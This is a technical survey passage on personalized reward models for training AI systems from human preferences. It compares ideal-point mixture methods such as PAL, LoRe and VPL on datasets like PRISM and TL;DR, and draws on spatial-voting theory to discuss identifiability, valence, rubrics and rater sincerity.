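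In a plane, the bisectors of five points create up to 46 regions, fewer than the 56 that ten unrelated lines can make, because the three bisectors of any three points meet at a single point. Single answers still cannot determine the shares of that many regions without an extra assumption. Tatli and colleagues conclude that their approach works on real data. Their test is good because the workers' linked answers provide a reference made without the single answers. The same data could also test the ideal-point model itself. Ten answers can form 1,024 patterns, of which at most 46 match a point in the plane, so it would be useful to know how many workers gave one of those 46.

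In a further experiment, Tatli and colleagues turned reviewers' ratings of 13 superhero films into answers to nine pairwise questions, with 50 reviewers for each question. They had no reference to check the reconstruction against. It is still less certain because, with 50 answers, the share of reviewers giving a particular answer has a standard error of up to seven percentage points.

### Tests on natural disagreement

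To test a personal reward model on natural disagreement, researchers need to know who gave each answer. Much of the evidence comes from two public datasets, TL;DR and PRISM. The TL;DR data used here are the actual choices of its paid workers, 40 of whom judged at least 50 pairs each. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and scored their responses.

Bose and colleagues compared their model, LoRe, with PAL, VPL and a shared reward on both datasets, averaging over 20 random splits. VPL uses a neural network to summarise a rater's answers as a list of numbers, which the reward model takes as an extra input. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with five random seeds.

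In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built a harder test from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They kept only users with at least five comparisons (723 from PRISM and 131 from Chatbot Arena) and only pairs of answers on which five AI judges disagreed. The second filter should favour models that can tell raters apart.

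The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly. The first six rows average over both raters in the training data and new raters, and the last two are for a base model with 3 billion parameters.

| Data | Study | Shared reward | PAL | LoRe | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 100 answers per rater | Bose and colleagues | 60.0 | 64.5 | 65.6 | 62.9 |
| TL;DR, 150 answers per rater | Bose and colleagues | 63.7 | 64.1 | 66.5 | 63.1 |
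| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 62.5 | 64.9 | 71.0 | 61.4 |
| TL;DR, 100 answers per rater | Lee and colleagues | 59.5 | 59.8 | 61.3 | 58.1 |
| TL;DR, 150 answers per rater | Lee and colleagues | 60.9 | 61.2 | 61.7 | 57.7 |
| PRISM | Lee and colleagues | 60.1 | 60.8 | 60.0 | 59.2 |
| PRISM, filtered | Ryan and colleagues | 61.7 | 56.8 | not run | 58.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, filtered | Ryan and colleagues | 69.0 | 60.6 | not run | 56.7 |

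In the rerun by Lee and colleagues, PAL beats the shared reward by 0.3 to 0.7 points, about as much as the scores vary between random seeds. Their own model, which represents raters by bell curves, scored highest, at 62% to 63% on PRISM and on the larger TL;DR sample.

Bose and colleagues found larger gains, but they were not dependable. On TL;DR, PAL's lead over the shared reward shrank from 4.5 points to 0.4 when each training rater gave 150 answers instead of 100. A shared reward cannot represent disagreement however many answers it is trained on, so most of PAL's lead at 100 answers probably came from learning the raters' common preferences faster. On PRISM, PAL predicted 70.8% of choices by raters in its training data, against 64.0% for the shared reward. For new raters, it predicted 59.0%, two points below the shared reward.

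LoRe's result on PRISM is the most impressive in the table. It scored 71% for new raters as well, ten points above the shared reward, with fewer than four examples from each of them. But when Lee and colleagues later reran the comparison, LoRe did no better on PRISM than the shared reward. They trained a small language model throughout, while Bose and colleagues had used fixed embeddings from an existing reward model. That difference could explain why the later scores are lower overall, but it doesn't as easily explain why the whole gain disappeared.

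In tests by Ryan and colleagues, PAL falls five to eight points behind the shared reward. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the gap widens to 10 points on PRISM and 12 on Chatbot Arena. The shared reward had the advantage of being trained on the full datasets, before filtering. A developer training a shared reward would have the same advantage, because it can learn from people who answered only once or twice, who are of little use for fitting a personal reward.

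Ryan and colleagues also tried personalisation without fitting any weights. They put a rater's past answers into a language model's prompt, sometimes with a persona the model had inferred from those answers, and asked it to guess the rater's next choice. With a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.8% on PRISM, but remained below the shared reward's accuracy on both. The past answers alone did at least as well as the answers and persona together. Adding the personas to the shared reward's input improved it slightly in half of the settings, always within the margin of error.

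PAL has been tested on TL;DR with both planted and natural disagreement. It beat an unpersonalised model by 34 points when length decided every choice, and by 0.3 to 4.5 points when the workers chose for themselves.

### Simulated users and rival methods

PAL has also scored below a shared reward on some planted preferences. In the PersonalLLM dataset, ten existing reward models score eight responses to each prompt, and each simulated user gives the ten scores different weights. In the most diverse setting, where nearly every user's preferences follow just one model's scores, PAL scored 85.7% against 86.4% for a shared reward in tests by Bose and colleagues, and 89.0% against 90.4% in tests by Lee and colleagues.

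A shared reward can do this well because each pair consists of a user's favourite and least favourite of the eight responses, and most of the ten reward models probably agree on which of those two is better. The data also suit LoRe, because they follow its formula, a weighted average of shared rewards. LoRe scored 93.8% in the tests by Bose and colleagues, but only 89.0% in the rerun.

Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model play 84 users, each with two traits, such as preferring short responses. After 20 answers from a new user, they used each method's reward to pick responses for that user. The responses picked with PAL beat unpersonalised ones 61% of the time, compared with 80% for VPL and 85% for their own method, reward factorization.

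They also ran a small trial with real people, using base rewards learned from the simulated users. Twenty-eight volunteers each made 15 choices, from which the model estimated their weights. Each volunteer then made 15 more choices between a response from GPT-4o and a version adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. If most volunteers wanted more detail than GPT-4o gives, for example, they would also have preferred responses with the same added detail for everyone. A fairer control would have given each volunteer a version adapted to someone else.

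All four teams that compared PAL with other methods on these datasets were proposing a rival method, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the baselines. Shenfeld and colleagues guarded against this by giving every method the same number of tuning runs, and Ryan and colleagues searched for good settings for each method. Other comparisons changed PAL or scored it on something other than raters' choices. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) replaced PAL's individual weights, since these exist only for raters in the training data, although Chen and colleagues do fit weights for new raters from a few answers. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), PAL did worse than a ranker that used no pairwise feedback from the user, but the score was the overlap in wording between the selected text and a reference text.

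### Better data

PRISM is a poor test of mixtures in one important respect, because its participants wrote their own prompts and so different raters almost never judged the same pair. A rater who asked mostly for recipes may have preferred long answers because recipes need them, and a personal reward model would represent this as a preference for length. The model could then predict that rater's other choices well without capturing any difference between that rater's preferences and other raters'.

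*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset that fixes much of this. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, and the median participant completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. Community Alignment's creators also found that a language model's responses to a prompt are usually too similar to reveal what people want, so they generated sets of responses that differ more. This greater variety spreads out the bisectors in an ideal-point model.

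Other datasets record several votes on each pair. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) use three of them (MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3) along with PersonalLLM. They model each response's reward as a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation, so a split vote need not mean that two responses are equally good. Pairwise votes cannot determine both quantities, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predictions unchanged. They therefore add rough labels that show whether a response meets a low standard of quality and whether it meets a high one.

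Fang and colleagues report better predictions on all four datasets. However, their model has no rater types, so it describes how much raters disagree but not who disagrees. A response could have a wide curve because two camps firmly disagree about it or because every rater wavers.

### What accuracy can say about the types

Raters can differ even when a mixture predicts their answers only slightly better than a shared reward does. Suppose raters belong to two equally common types that disagree about one pair in five, and each rater gives their own type's answer 75% of the time. A shared reward can predict 70% of answers, since it gets 75% right on the pairs where the types agree and 50% on the rest. Knowing every rater's type would raise this to 75%, so the largest possible gain is five percentage points.

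Even that isn't possible with few answers per rater. The table assumes that both types are known exactly and that the model only has to infer each rater's type.

| Answers per rater | Raters assigned to the right type | Gain over a shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65% | 1.5 points |
| 26 | 88% | 3.8 points |
| Unlimited | 100% | 5 points |

Bose and colleagues had about four answers from each rater in PRISM, so gains of a point or less could occur whether or not raters have real and lasting differences. Community Alignment offers roughly twenty-six answers per rater, if each conversation yields one, which should be enough to tell whether such differences exist.

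Accuracy is also a blunt measure because it counts only whether the model favours the response that the rater chose, so a prediction of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. Estimating what share of a population prefers each response requires accurate probabilities. Lee and colleagues measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. On PRISM, the gap was 8.4 percentage points for the shared reward and 2.7 for their model, a much larger improvement than the two or three points in accuracy. Some of this improvement may not come from modelling raters' differences, because their method deliberately pulls uncertain predictions towards 50%, and a developer could do the same to a shared reward.

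A model can be similarly accurate on every run and still find different types of rater. Chen and colleagues trained PAL-B on the planted TL;DR data with five random seeds, and its accuracy varied by about a point, but the runs could still have found quite different prototypes. Comparing the prototypes directly would be misleading, because different sets can give identical predictions. A developer could instead check whether the same raters end up close together in each run. They could also split every rater's answers in half, fit the model to each half, and see whether the two fits group the raters the same way.

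The number of types is no easier to pin down. Chen and colleagues recommend choosing $K$ by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out answers. In their simulations, this came closer to the true number when raters gave more answers. On real data, the result depends on the method:

- Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six base rewards on PRISM, although they had replaced its sparse answers with labels from a language model. A matrix decomposition of the table of answers also suggested about six.
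- Lee and colleagues tried 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. The best value was 12 on PRISM and 8 on TL;DR.

The TL;DR training data came from only 20 workers, so we shouldn't conclude that they fall into eight types. A value of $K$ chosen this way shows how complex a model the data can support, and it would probably change with more answers from the same raters.

Naming the types can make them look more real than they are. Lee and colleagues asked the language model Claude to describe what drove the choices of the raters nearest each base reward, and got labels such as "Conversational & Natural" and "Empathetic & Principled". But a capable language model will find a description for almost any set of choices, even random ones. The labels would be stronger evidence that the types are real if a second person or model, given only the labels, could match them to new raters' answers.

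The precinct model was compared with surveys, and Ryan and colleagues similarly compared their personas with the sentence or two that each PRISM participant had written beforehand about what they wanted from an AI system. They asked GPT-4o mini whether each persona was a strong match for that statement. With the largest model, 56% of personas matched the statement of the person they described, and 46% to 47% matched that of a randomly chosen participant. The smaller models' personas did not beat chance by a statistically significant margin.

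Demographic details were less informative. The largest model's accuracy was 54% with or without a PRISM participant's demographics, so fitted types may not correspond to age, sex or country. Raters' own statements of what they want are a better standard for judging a mixture. If its types are real, raters whose weights favour the same prototype should have written more similar statements than raters whose weights favour different ones.

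## Do raters and responses share one issue space?

An ideal-point model can fail because its space is wrong, even if raters have firm, lasting preferences. Researchers who model elections assume that all voters see a given candidate at the same position in a space with one or two dimensions, and they can measure that position without using the votes, as Nahm and colleagues did with donation records. For responses, researchers have only embeddings, and raters may ignore most of an embedding's dimensions.

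### Positions learned from choices

*Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) uses one person's pairwise answers to estimate both their ideal point and how they measure distance. It assumes that each item's features, such as a shoe's price and material, are fixed and known. Price may matter more than colour, and features may interact, so that a shopper who likes one material at 50 dollars prefers another at 200. Xu and Davenport prove that the answers can determine the ideal point only if every direction has some weight in the distance. If a shopper doesn't care about colour, there is no favourite colour to find. The answers determine the distance only up to a constant factor, which affects neither the ideal point nor the ranking.

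Responses don't come with measured values for warmth or formality, so Chen and colleagues learn each response's position from the same comparisons that the position is meant to explain. If Nahm and colleagues had placed the candidates wherever they best fit the vote shares, they could have explained any surprising result by moving the candidates instead of the voters.

Even unlimited answers would leave several features of a learned space arbitrary:

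- The origin. Adding the same vector to every response and every ideal point changes no distance.
- The directions of the axes. We can rotate the whole space, so no axis stands for detail unless someone puts it there.
- Left and right. A mirror image of the space fits equally well.
- The scale. Doubling every coordinate quadruples the differences in squared distance, and errors four times as large cancel this out.

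Developers usually set the scale by fixing the size of the errors, so distances are measured relative to the errors. If one company's raters make errors four times as large as another's, the same two camps will appear half as far apart.

Models with linear weights leave the issue space even less determined, as Shenfeld and colleagues noted of their factorization. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) gives each rater weights on a small set of learned features and splits those weights into a shared part and a personal deviation. Without changing any prediction, a researcher could make one of these features resemble a named concept, such as confidence, as much or as little as they liked. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only the complete score of a rater or of the population.

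### Linear models in disguise

The ideal-point model implies that a response can have too much of a feature. This claim could be false when positions are known, but it loses most of its content when they are learned, because a model in which more is always better can then be rewritten as an ideal-point model. The derivation only requires expanding a squared distance.

Suppose rater $i$ scores response $x$ by

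$$b(x) + w_i\cdot\phi(x)$$

where $\phi(x)$ is a list of $d$ learned features, $w_i$ holds the rater's weights, and the intercept $b(x)$ is the same for all raters. If $b$ and $\phi$ are bounded, as they always are on a finite set of responses, we can pick a constant $M$ at least as large as $b(x)+\|\phi(x)\|^2$ for every response. Now give responses and raters one more coordinate:

$$f(x) = \left(\phi(x),\ \sqrt{M - b(x) - \|\phi(x)\|^2}\right), \qquad a_i = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}w_i,\ 0\right)$$

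Expanding the square gives

$$-\|f(x)-a_i\|^2 = b(x) + w_i\cdot\phi(x) - M - \tfrac{1}{4}\|w_i\|^2$$

The last two terms are the same for every response, so they cancel when we compare two responses. The linear model in $d$ dimensions therefore gives each rater's answers the same probabilities as the ideal-point model in $d+1$ dimensions, with every rater at coordinate 0 in the extra dimension.

Engineers who build search systems know the case without an intercept. *Fast and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search for High-Dimensional LLM Embeddings* (2026) uses it to turn a search for the largest inner product into a search for the nearest point, and *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) credits the method to Bachrach and colleagues (2014). *GleanVec* (2024) instead turns distances into inner products, also by adding one coordinate.

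Here is the rewriting for the three responses A, B and C and a rater who always wants more detail, with a weight of 1 on it, no intercept and $M = 4$:

| Response | Detail | Extra coordinate | Linear score | Squared distance from (0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4.25 |
| B | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 3.25 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.25 |

The distances fall by 1 at each step, as the scores rise by 1. The exhaustive response C is the nearest to the rater, who would like an even longer one more. A developer who looked only at the rater's first coordinate, 0.5, would wrongly conclude that this person wants a fairly brief answer.

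A good fit by an ideal-point model with learned positions therefore doesn't show that raters have ideal points. The rewriting also preserves prototypes. If a rater's weights are an average of several prototypes' weights, the rater's ideal point is the same average of the prototypes' ideal points. LoRe, Bose and colleagues' model that blends shared reward functions without using distances, is thus also an ideal-point model with one extra dimension. Chen and colleagues come close to saying this when they describe an ordinary reward model as an ideal-point model in which differences in reward replace differences in distance. Some researchers already use the terms of the two kinds of model interchangeably. For example, the version of PAL that Ryan and colleagues tested has an "ideal point" for each rater but scores a response by its inner product with that point.

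To find out whether raters have ideal points, a developer has to fix the features before fitting, for instance by counting words, and then test the weight on the squared feature. Even this has been hard for political scientists, who have argued since 1989 over whether voters choose the nearest candidate or follow a directional rule. Under the directional rule, voters prefer candidates on their own side of a neutral point and, among those, prefer the more intense. A voter's liking for a candidate is then the product of their two positions, so the rule is a model with linear weights.

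Lewis and King (1999), in *No Evidence on Directional vs. Proximity Voting*, show that the two theories differ only in squared terms. They used a 1989 Norwegian election survey in which voters rated seven parties and placed the parties and themselves on six issues. When they used each voter's own placement of the parties, the estimated penalty on a party's squared position was positive on five issues, as proximity voting requires. Defenders of directional voting prefer each party's average placement, because voters may place the parties they like close to themselves. With average placements, the estimate was negative on five issues and its standard error was nearly four times as large. Lewis and King conclude that the data can't distinguish between the theories, and that each side's result depends on an assumption it has not tested.

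An experiment could better distinguish the directional rule from the nearest-candidate rule, because the researcher can set the positions. *Candidate Positioning and Voter Choice* (2008) describes a voter who leans only mildly to one side. This voter would prefer a forceful advocate of that side under the directional rule, but the closest candidate, even one from the other side, under the nearest-candidate rule. To run a similar test on raters, a company could write the same answer at three lengths and check whether people who prefer the medium version to the short one also prefer the longest to the medium.

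### Quality that everyone wants

In 1963 the political scientist Donald Stokes objected that spatial models leave out valence issues, such as prosperity or honest government, on which voters all want the same thing and choose the party they trust to deliver it. Henry and Mourifié (2011), in *Euclidean Revealed Preferences*, describe the difference as one of satiation, because a voter can find a candidate too conservative but not too competent.

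A correct response has a valence advantage over an incorrect one, because nearly all raters prefer fewer errors. Suppose a detailed, correct response is known to be at 2 on a scale of detail, and a short, wrong one at 0. If correctness is worth 5 units of squared distance, the cut-point moves from 1 to −0.25, and raters with ideal points at 0 and at 2 both choose the correct response. A model without valence would place both ideal points above 1.

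We can add a common quality term $v(x)$ to the model. The score of response $x$ for rater $i$ becomes

$$v(x) - \|f(x)-a_i\|^2 = 2a_i\cdot f(x) + \left[v(x) - \|f(x)\|^2\right] - \|a_i\|^2$$

The last term cancels in every comparison. Quality appears only inside the square brackets, so when positions are learned, pairwise answers can determine the difference $v(x)-\|f(x)\|^2$ but not $v(x)$ and $\|f(x)\|^2$ separately. The first term doesn't help separate them, because it stays the same if we double every position and halve every ideal point.

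For example, suppose half the raters have ideal points at −1 and half at 1, and they compare two equally good responses, one at 1 and one at 0. With a logistic link, the raters at 1 choose the response at 1 in 73% of cases and the raters at −1 choose it in 5%. Raters at −0.5 and 0.5 would choose at the same rates if the response at 1 were instead at 2 and its quality were 3 units higher. So we can't tell from the answers how far apart the raters are, or the position and quality of the response.

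The common term also prevents comparisons from determining where raters stand relative to responses. If we move all the ideal points by a vector $t$ and subtract $2t\cdot f(x)$ from the quality of each response, every comparison stays the same. The comparisons therefore can't distinguish raters whose ideal responses are all very detailed from raters whose ideal points are more modest but who also value detail in itself. Nahm and colleagues could compare voters with candidates on one scale, but such a comparison has no fixed meaning when positions and valence are learned.

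Without a separate quality term, a model with learned positions can store quality in a spare dimension by placing the raters at 0 and better responses closer to 0. This predicts choices well within the range of the training data, but it limits how much quality the model can represent, because no response can be closer to the raters than one at 0. Developers use reward models to train systems that should become better than the ones the raters saw. Beyond that limit, the model might score a more accurate response no higher, or even lower.

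When developers can check an answer, they could measure correctness separately and study taste only among equally correct responses. When they can't, a term shared by all raters might not measure quality. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the probabilities of raters' choices can't separate what raters value from how much attention they pay and what they choose by default. For any values we assume the raters have, some set of defaults reproduces the data. If all raters lean towards longer responses, they may judge those responses to be better or may only be choosing them out of habit.

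### The same space for every prompt

Left and right mean roughly the same thing in every congressional race, so Nahm and colleagues could combine precincts from different districts. What matters in a response varies more from prompt to prompt. Length may matter most in a recipe and tone in a letter of condolence, and we probably can't learn much about how someone would want the letter worded from how long they like their recipes.

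PAL-B deals with part of this, because each prototype can represent different preferences for recipes and condolences. But each rater keeps the same weights on the prototypes for every prompt. Suppose one prototype represents a preference for long recipes and formal condolences, and the other for short recipes and warm condolences. For a rater who wants long recipes and warm condolences, more weight on the first prototype improves the predictions about recipes and worsens those about condolences. A third prototype would solve the problem, and each further independent taste needs at least one more, so ten independent tastes need at least eleven prototypes. A finite mixture would need 1,024 types, one for every combination of those tastes.

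Learning the space also means deciding which responses count as different. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study this for a single reward shared by all raters in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. In their example, two-thirds of choices favour response A over B, B over C, and C over A. No single score can reproduce this cycle. An embedding that gives A and C the same position hides the cycle, but the model then predicts an even split between them. They prove that as an embedding gets richer, the loss from merging responses shrinks, while a lower bound on the loss from comparisons that no single reward can fit grows. In their tests on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an intermediate number of dimensions often fitted best.

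A mixture of ideal points is less constrained. Three equally common types can produce the cycle exactly in a plane, but not on a line, where choosing the nearest option never leads to majority cycles. The number of dimensions that suits a shared reward is therefore a poor guide to how many a mixture needs. A developer who chooses too few dimensions rules out some kinds of disagreement before looking at the data.

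### The same space for every rater

PAL uses one map for all raters, so it assumes that they agree on which responses are similar. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, make the same assumption and ask whether the shared distance can be learned when each person answers fewer questions than there are dimensions. They prove that such answers may reveal nothing about the distance, even with infinitely many people. But the distance can be learned if the items fall into groups that each vary in only a few ways. Each person can then help to determine the distance within a group, and the results for the groups can be combined. Responses to similar prompts might have this structure, but that would need to be tested.

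A deeper problem arises if raters understand the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful" in *Position*, a paper on whether pairwise feedback records real preferences. One rater may read the word as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Psychologists call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. Two raters could agree on which response is more informative and which is more supportive, and still choose opposite responses.

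A mixture would fit these raters very well, with one type that favours information and another that favours support, but nothing in the answers would show that the types come from two readings of a word. A company can give raters different responses if they want different things, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it should fix the question if raters read it differently.

Asking raters the same question twice doesn't reveal whether they interpret it differently, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviews, or a method from educational testing called differential item functioning. Test designers compare people of equal overall ability and look for questions that one group still finds harder. The equivalent for raters is to compare people whose answers to other pairs imply the same ideal point, and look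 for pairs on which groups of them still disagree. This works only if the raters understand the other pairs in the same way, so it can miss different readings of a word in the instructions, which affects every pair. A simpler check is to give a random half of the raters a more precise question. If the sizes of the types differ between the halves, they partly reflect the wording.

### Anchors

Political scientists have a standard remedy for a related problem. In surveys, people place themselves and the candidates on a numbered scale from liberal to conservative, but they use the numbers differently. In 1977 John Aldrich and Richard McKelvey proposed that each voter sees the candidates where they really are and then reports them with a personal shift $\alpha_i$ and stretch $\beta_i$:

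$$\text{reported position} = \alpha_i + \beta_i \times \text{true position} + \text{error}$$

All voters place the same candidates, so researchers can use the candidates as anchors to estimate each voter's shift and stretch, then remove both from the voter's self-placement. Suppose two candidates are at −1 and 1. One voter places them at 2 and 6 and herself at 4, which puts her at 0. Another also places himself at 4 but places the candidates at 4 and 6, which puts him at −1, level with the candidate on the left.

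Raters who score responses have the same problem. *PEBS* (2026) starts from the observation that raters use a 0–100 scale differently, and it applies a separate correction for each rater. Pairwise answers involve no scale, so anchors would serve a different purpose there. Every rater could place the same few responses on named scales, such as how detailed and how warm they are. In a space with $d$ dimensions, $d+1$ anchors that don't all lie in one hyperplane are enough to fix the origin, axes and units, and to undo any linear stretching. If no shift and stretch could make a rater's placements match everyone else's, the company would know that this person perceives the responses differently. Raters could also mark their own ideal on each scale, as voters do. Any preference that all raters shared, and that the marked ideals and known positions didn't explain, would then be an estimate of valence.

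Fang and colleagues have tried something close to this. Their anchors are the low and high standards of quality, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the inverse-normal transforms of the chances that a response meets each standard, then its standard deviation $s$ and mean reward $r$ are

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that passes the first 84% of the time and the second 16% of the time has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. As in Aldrich and McKelvey's method, two known points are enough to solve for two unknowns. But Fang and colleagues took the labels from existing reward models or from quality scores, including scores from AI judges, and applied the same thresholds to everyone. Their anchors fix the scale of the scores but do not test whether raters share it.

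Writing good anchors is hard. Raters may describe a response they like as clear, much as voters may place a party they like close to themselves. A language model could write the anchors, but Eldagla and colleagues found that the choice of model matters. They gave two models identical prompts to write pairs of texts that differed in a single concept, then compared the resulting directions in the embedding. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. The similarity was 0.95 for creativity and 0.76 for confidence, but −0.25 for repetition, even though both models' texts looked correct. When they split each model's texts in half, the directions were consistent, so sampling error doesn't explain the disagreement between models. Averaging over several models and asking people to check the anchors would both help.

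Anchors also can't fix a vague question. If some raters judge whether a response is "informative" and others whether it is "supportive", shifting or stretching their scales won't make their ratings measure the same thing, so a company that cares about both should ask about each separately.

### Voters fail the test too

Real voters don't follow the spatial model perfectly, so it would be unfair to expect raters to. Henry and Mourifié tested the model on Americans who had voted for president, senator and representative in the same election. They used voting records in Congress to place the candidates on a plane, with one axis for economic conservatism and one for social issues. The three bisectors between opposing candidates divide the plane into seven regions, but there are eight ways to vote in three two-candidate races. One way of voting therefore matches no ideal point, and too many people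 voted that way to be consistent with the model.

Henry and Mourifié tested the spatial voting model under assumptions that favoured it. They assigned candidates who had never held office the positions that best fitted the model. They also let voters differ in how much they weighted each axis and in how the axes interacted. They still rejected the model at the 99% level for the elections of 2000, 2004 and 2008.

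Adding a term for how much a voter likes a candidate, apart from the candidate's position, can reconcile the model with the votes. In one version, this term had to be at least a quarter of the average squared distance between a Democrat and a Republican, and that minimum fell by half between 2000 and 2008. The term is called valence, but it varies from voter to voter, so it also covers personal loyalties and mistakes. The test thus rules out voters always choosing the nearest candidate, but it allows for them usually doing so, which is all that a noisy ideal-point model assumes.

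Such a test is possible only when people make more choices than the space has dimensions, and when the positions are not learned from those choices. In an embedding with 1,000 dimensions, any six answers about unrelated pairs fit some ideal point. A typical participant in PRISM has about six conversations, so their choices could not contradict the model even if its positions were fixed. Learning the positions gives the model still more freedom to fit the choices.

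### Does the space have to be real?

To train an AI system, developers need only the differences between a reward model's scores, which don't depend on the origin, the rotation or how the model divides quality from position. For predicting familiar raters' choices between familiar kinds of response, the space could therefore be no more than a convenient way to store what raters have in common. Statements about how divided raters are or what each type wants need more justification, because they depend on those arbitrary parts of the model.

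The defence also requires the shared space to predict individual differences, and Eldagla and colleagues found no sign that it does. They fitted their model to 200 English-speaking raters from Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 pairs each. Setting all the personal deviations to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and results were no better for the raters with the most answers. The shared part alone was three points more accurate than the reward model they had started from, both for new raters and for those it was fitted to. When they fitted a personal deviation to five answers from a new rater, accuracy fell by about one point. Personal deviations did not reliably improve accuracy on PRISM either.

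The method can find differences between raters when they exist in the form it is designed to detect. For simulated raters with planted tastes, a rater's own score predicted held-out choices 40 points better than another rater's score. When Eldagla and colleagues planted two groups with opposite tastes in PRISM's real responses, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

They also found an error in the published code for LoRe. The code formatted the chosen response as ordinary text and the rejected one as a list with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response by its punctuation. Bose and colleagues confirmed to them that the error had affected the accuracies reported for LoRe. The error probably explains why LoRe's ten-point lead on PRISM disappeared when Lee and colleagues reran the comparison, and it casts doubt on the other scores from the original comparison, including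 PAL's.

Eldagla and colleagues used linear weights, but their results bear directly on ideal points because raters with ideal points share the squared term and differ only in their linear weights. If raters had clearly different ideal points along a few directions of this embedding, the personal deviations should have shown it. The analysis could have missed weaker differences, or differences that only another embedding or a curved map would show. Eldagla and colleagues also used a single base model, and even with planted tastes they matched only about half of the simulated raters to the right taste.

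## Do raters answer as sincerely as the model assumes?

An ideal-point model assumes that every answer is sincere, meaning that the person chose the option they prefer. Nahm and colleagues assumed this of voters, which is a mild assumption when there are two candidates, because voting for the less-liked candidate can only help that candidate win. If there is a third candidate, voters whose favourite has no chance may do better by voting for their second choice. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites a theorem from the 1970s by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. According to the theorem, a voting rule that never rewards insincerity must either always follow the same voter or only ever choose between the same two options.

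A rater's answer about two responses has effects beyond that pair, because the reward model uses it to score many others. The company also pays raters, gives them instructions and usually wants an answer to every question, whereas voters with no preference can stay at home. In *A Density Estimation Perspective on Learning from Pairwise Human Preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2024) call wrong assumptions about how raters behave "annotator misspecification" and find that they lead to poorly adapted AI systems. Four departures from sincerity matter most for a mixture: raters may follow instructions instead of their own taste, answer carelessly, answer without having a preference, or answer strategically.

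### Rubrics, reference labels and pay

Many companies don't ask raters for their own preferences. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have the authority to decide as representatives of the public.

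InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, is Coyne's main example of the first role. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In a 2022 project, Anthropic's researchers let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. A mixture of ideal points makes sense only if raters give their own preferences. If their job is to extend the designers' judgments, the only ideal point to find is the designers', and raters differ only in how well they guess it.

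According to Chen and colleagues, a strict rubric "crowdsources the criteria" instead of eliciting people's preferences. In Pick-a-Pic's training set, more than one person judged 12,487 of the image pairs, and they disagreed on only 701 (6%). The validation and test sets contain no disagreements, which may be why a single prototype was enough there. The researchers who collected the TL;DR data kept only workers who agreed with them well enough, and those who collected ImageReward, another set of image comparisons, used agreement to decide whom to hire.

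Newer projects have similar rules. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters compared research reports. They had to match at least 80% of a set of reference labels before they could start. The stated aim was to align how they understood four criteria, which the paper's guidelines left them free to weight as they liked. But someone who weights the criteria unusually is more likely to fail the test. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of legal questions for testing reward models, keeps a pair only if a person working from a rubric agrees with the automatic preference. *Omni-Reward* (2025) dropped 15% of its samples because raters could not agree. These filters suit a benchmark that needs right answers, but they remove the answers that would distinguish one type of rater from another.

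A rubric distorts a mixture by drawing the types together. Suppose a rater with ideal point $a$ gives a weight $\lambda$ to a rubric whose ideal response lies at $r$, and so answers as if their ideal point were

$$(1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\, r$$

All distances between raters then shrink by a factor of $1-\lambda$. For example, suppose a rubric asks for some explanation, which puts it at 1 on the scale of detail, between the raters at 0 and 2. If the raters give the rubric a weight of three-quarters, they answer as if they were at 0.75 and 1.25. Both groups choose response B over A and over C, and they disagree only about A and C. A mixture could still find the correct shares, 60% and 40%, but it would describe two groups with nearly the same taste.

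A screening test changes each type's share of the raters. Suppose two types disagree about 30% of pairs, and each rater gives their own type's answer 90% of the time. The larger type makes up 60% of applicants, and the test's reference labels follow its taste. Applicants of the larger type then match 90% of the labels on average, and the others match 66%. If the test has 20 pairs and a pass mark of 75%, 99% of the larger type pass but only 28% of the smaller type do. The smaller type's share falls from 40% of applicants to 16% of the raters hired.

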